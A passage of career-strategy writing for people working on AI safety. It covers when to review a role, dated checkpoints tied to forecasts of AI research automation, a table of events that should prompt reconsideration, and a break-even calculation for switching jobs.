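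People may also stay in a role after it has lost its influence. A lab employee might notice that managers ask for her opinion only after they have set the launch date, or that her tests no longer cover the models her colleagues use. Advocates find it harder to tell when they have lost influence. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* warns that events outside a campaign's control can derail it and that advocates often struggle to measure their contribution. They can still check whether legislators use their wording and whether officials return their calls. If neither happens for a year, they have probably lost the access they had.

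The last mistake is for too many people to change roles at once. An alarming report might persuade hundreds of people to apply to the same three labs in the same month. Each may have a good reason, but together they could leave training programmes without mentors and evaluation organisations without staff. An applicant may be part of such a rush if the job has hundreds of good applicants, especially if her current post would stay empty for months. Before accepting an offer, she should find out who would replace her and who would get the new job if she declined it.

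### When to review the choice

Reviewing a career on a few fixed dates would work better than reviewing it after every news story, which wastes time, or every five years, which could miss the whole period that matters.

By the end of June 2027, it should be clear whether companies have kept their promises on auditors and outside evaluators, and whether Anthropic employees' donations have begun to reach charities. That would be a good time for outside researchers and funders to check their assumptions about access and money.

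People who took a job because they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can check in January 2028 whether it arrived. If it didn't, they should ask why. A deliberate slowdown might mean the danger is still close, while a technical obstacle would be a better reason to begin training or other work that takes a long time to produce results.

In January 2029, a new American president will take office and the period with the largest adjusted weight will end. Greenblatt estimated a bit below a 30 per cent chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028 and nothing else has changed his mind, these estimates imply that his 50 per cent should fall to about 30 per cent. Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose forecast of 60 per cent by the end of 2028 Todd cites, would have to revise his views more.

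Some events should prompt a review sooner. The thresholds below are suggestions, and people should adjust them to their own circumstances before anything happens.

| Observable change | Who should reconsider | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A leading lab reports that AI leads half of its research | Lab employees and applicants | Employees press for computing power and firm rules while the company needs them; applicants without rare skills consider evaluators or government |
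| A lab goes six months without releasing its best model | People who test public releases | Move to testing models used inside the company |
| A company withdraws an evaluator's access | Outside researchers and officials | Make the withdrawal public and seek a legal right of access |
| A government gains the power to inspect unreleased models | Evaluators and lab testers | Apply in the regulator's first round of hiring |
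| Half of a programme's graduates have no relevant work after six months | Field-builders | Recruit experienced people or help employers hire |
| Most grant recipients can't name anyone they would hire with more money | Funders | Pay for founders and managers first |
| A serious incident happens while a legislature is sitting | Advocates | Offer finished text to the sponsors of bills already under discussion |

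Any one of these events justifies making calls or sending an application. Resigning should usually require a second, independent sign, because a single figure can be misleading.

The time lost in changing roles also matters. If a person does no useful work for *g* months between roles, and the new role is *r* times as effective as the old one, she breaks even *gr*/(*r* − 1) months after leaving the old role. If the gap is ten months and the new role is 50 per cent more effective, she breaks even after 30 months. If she keeps working until the new job begins and loses only two months to the handover, she breaks even after six. She should therefore apply while she still has her old job. If the new job needs a security clearance, she should apply about ten months before she expects to be needed, which may be well before any of the events in the table.
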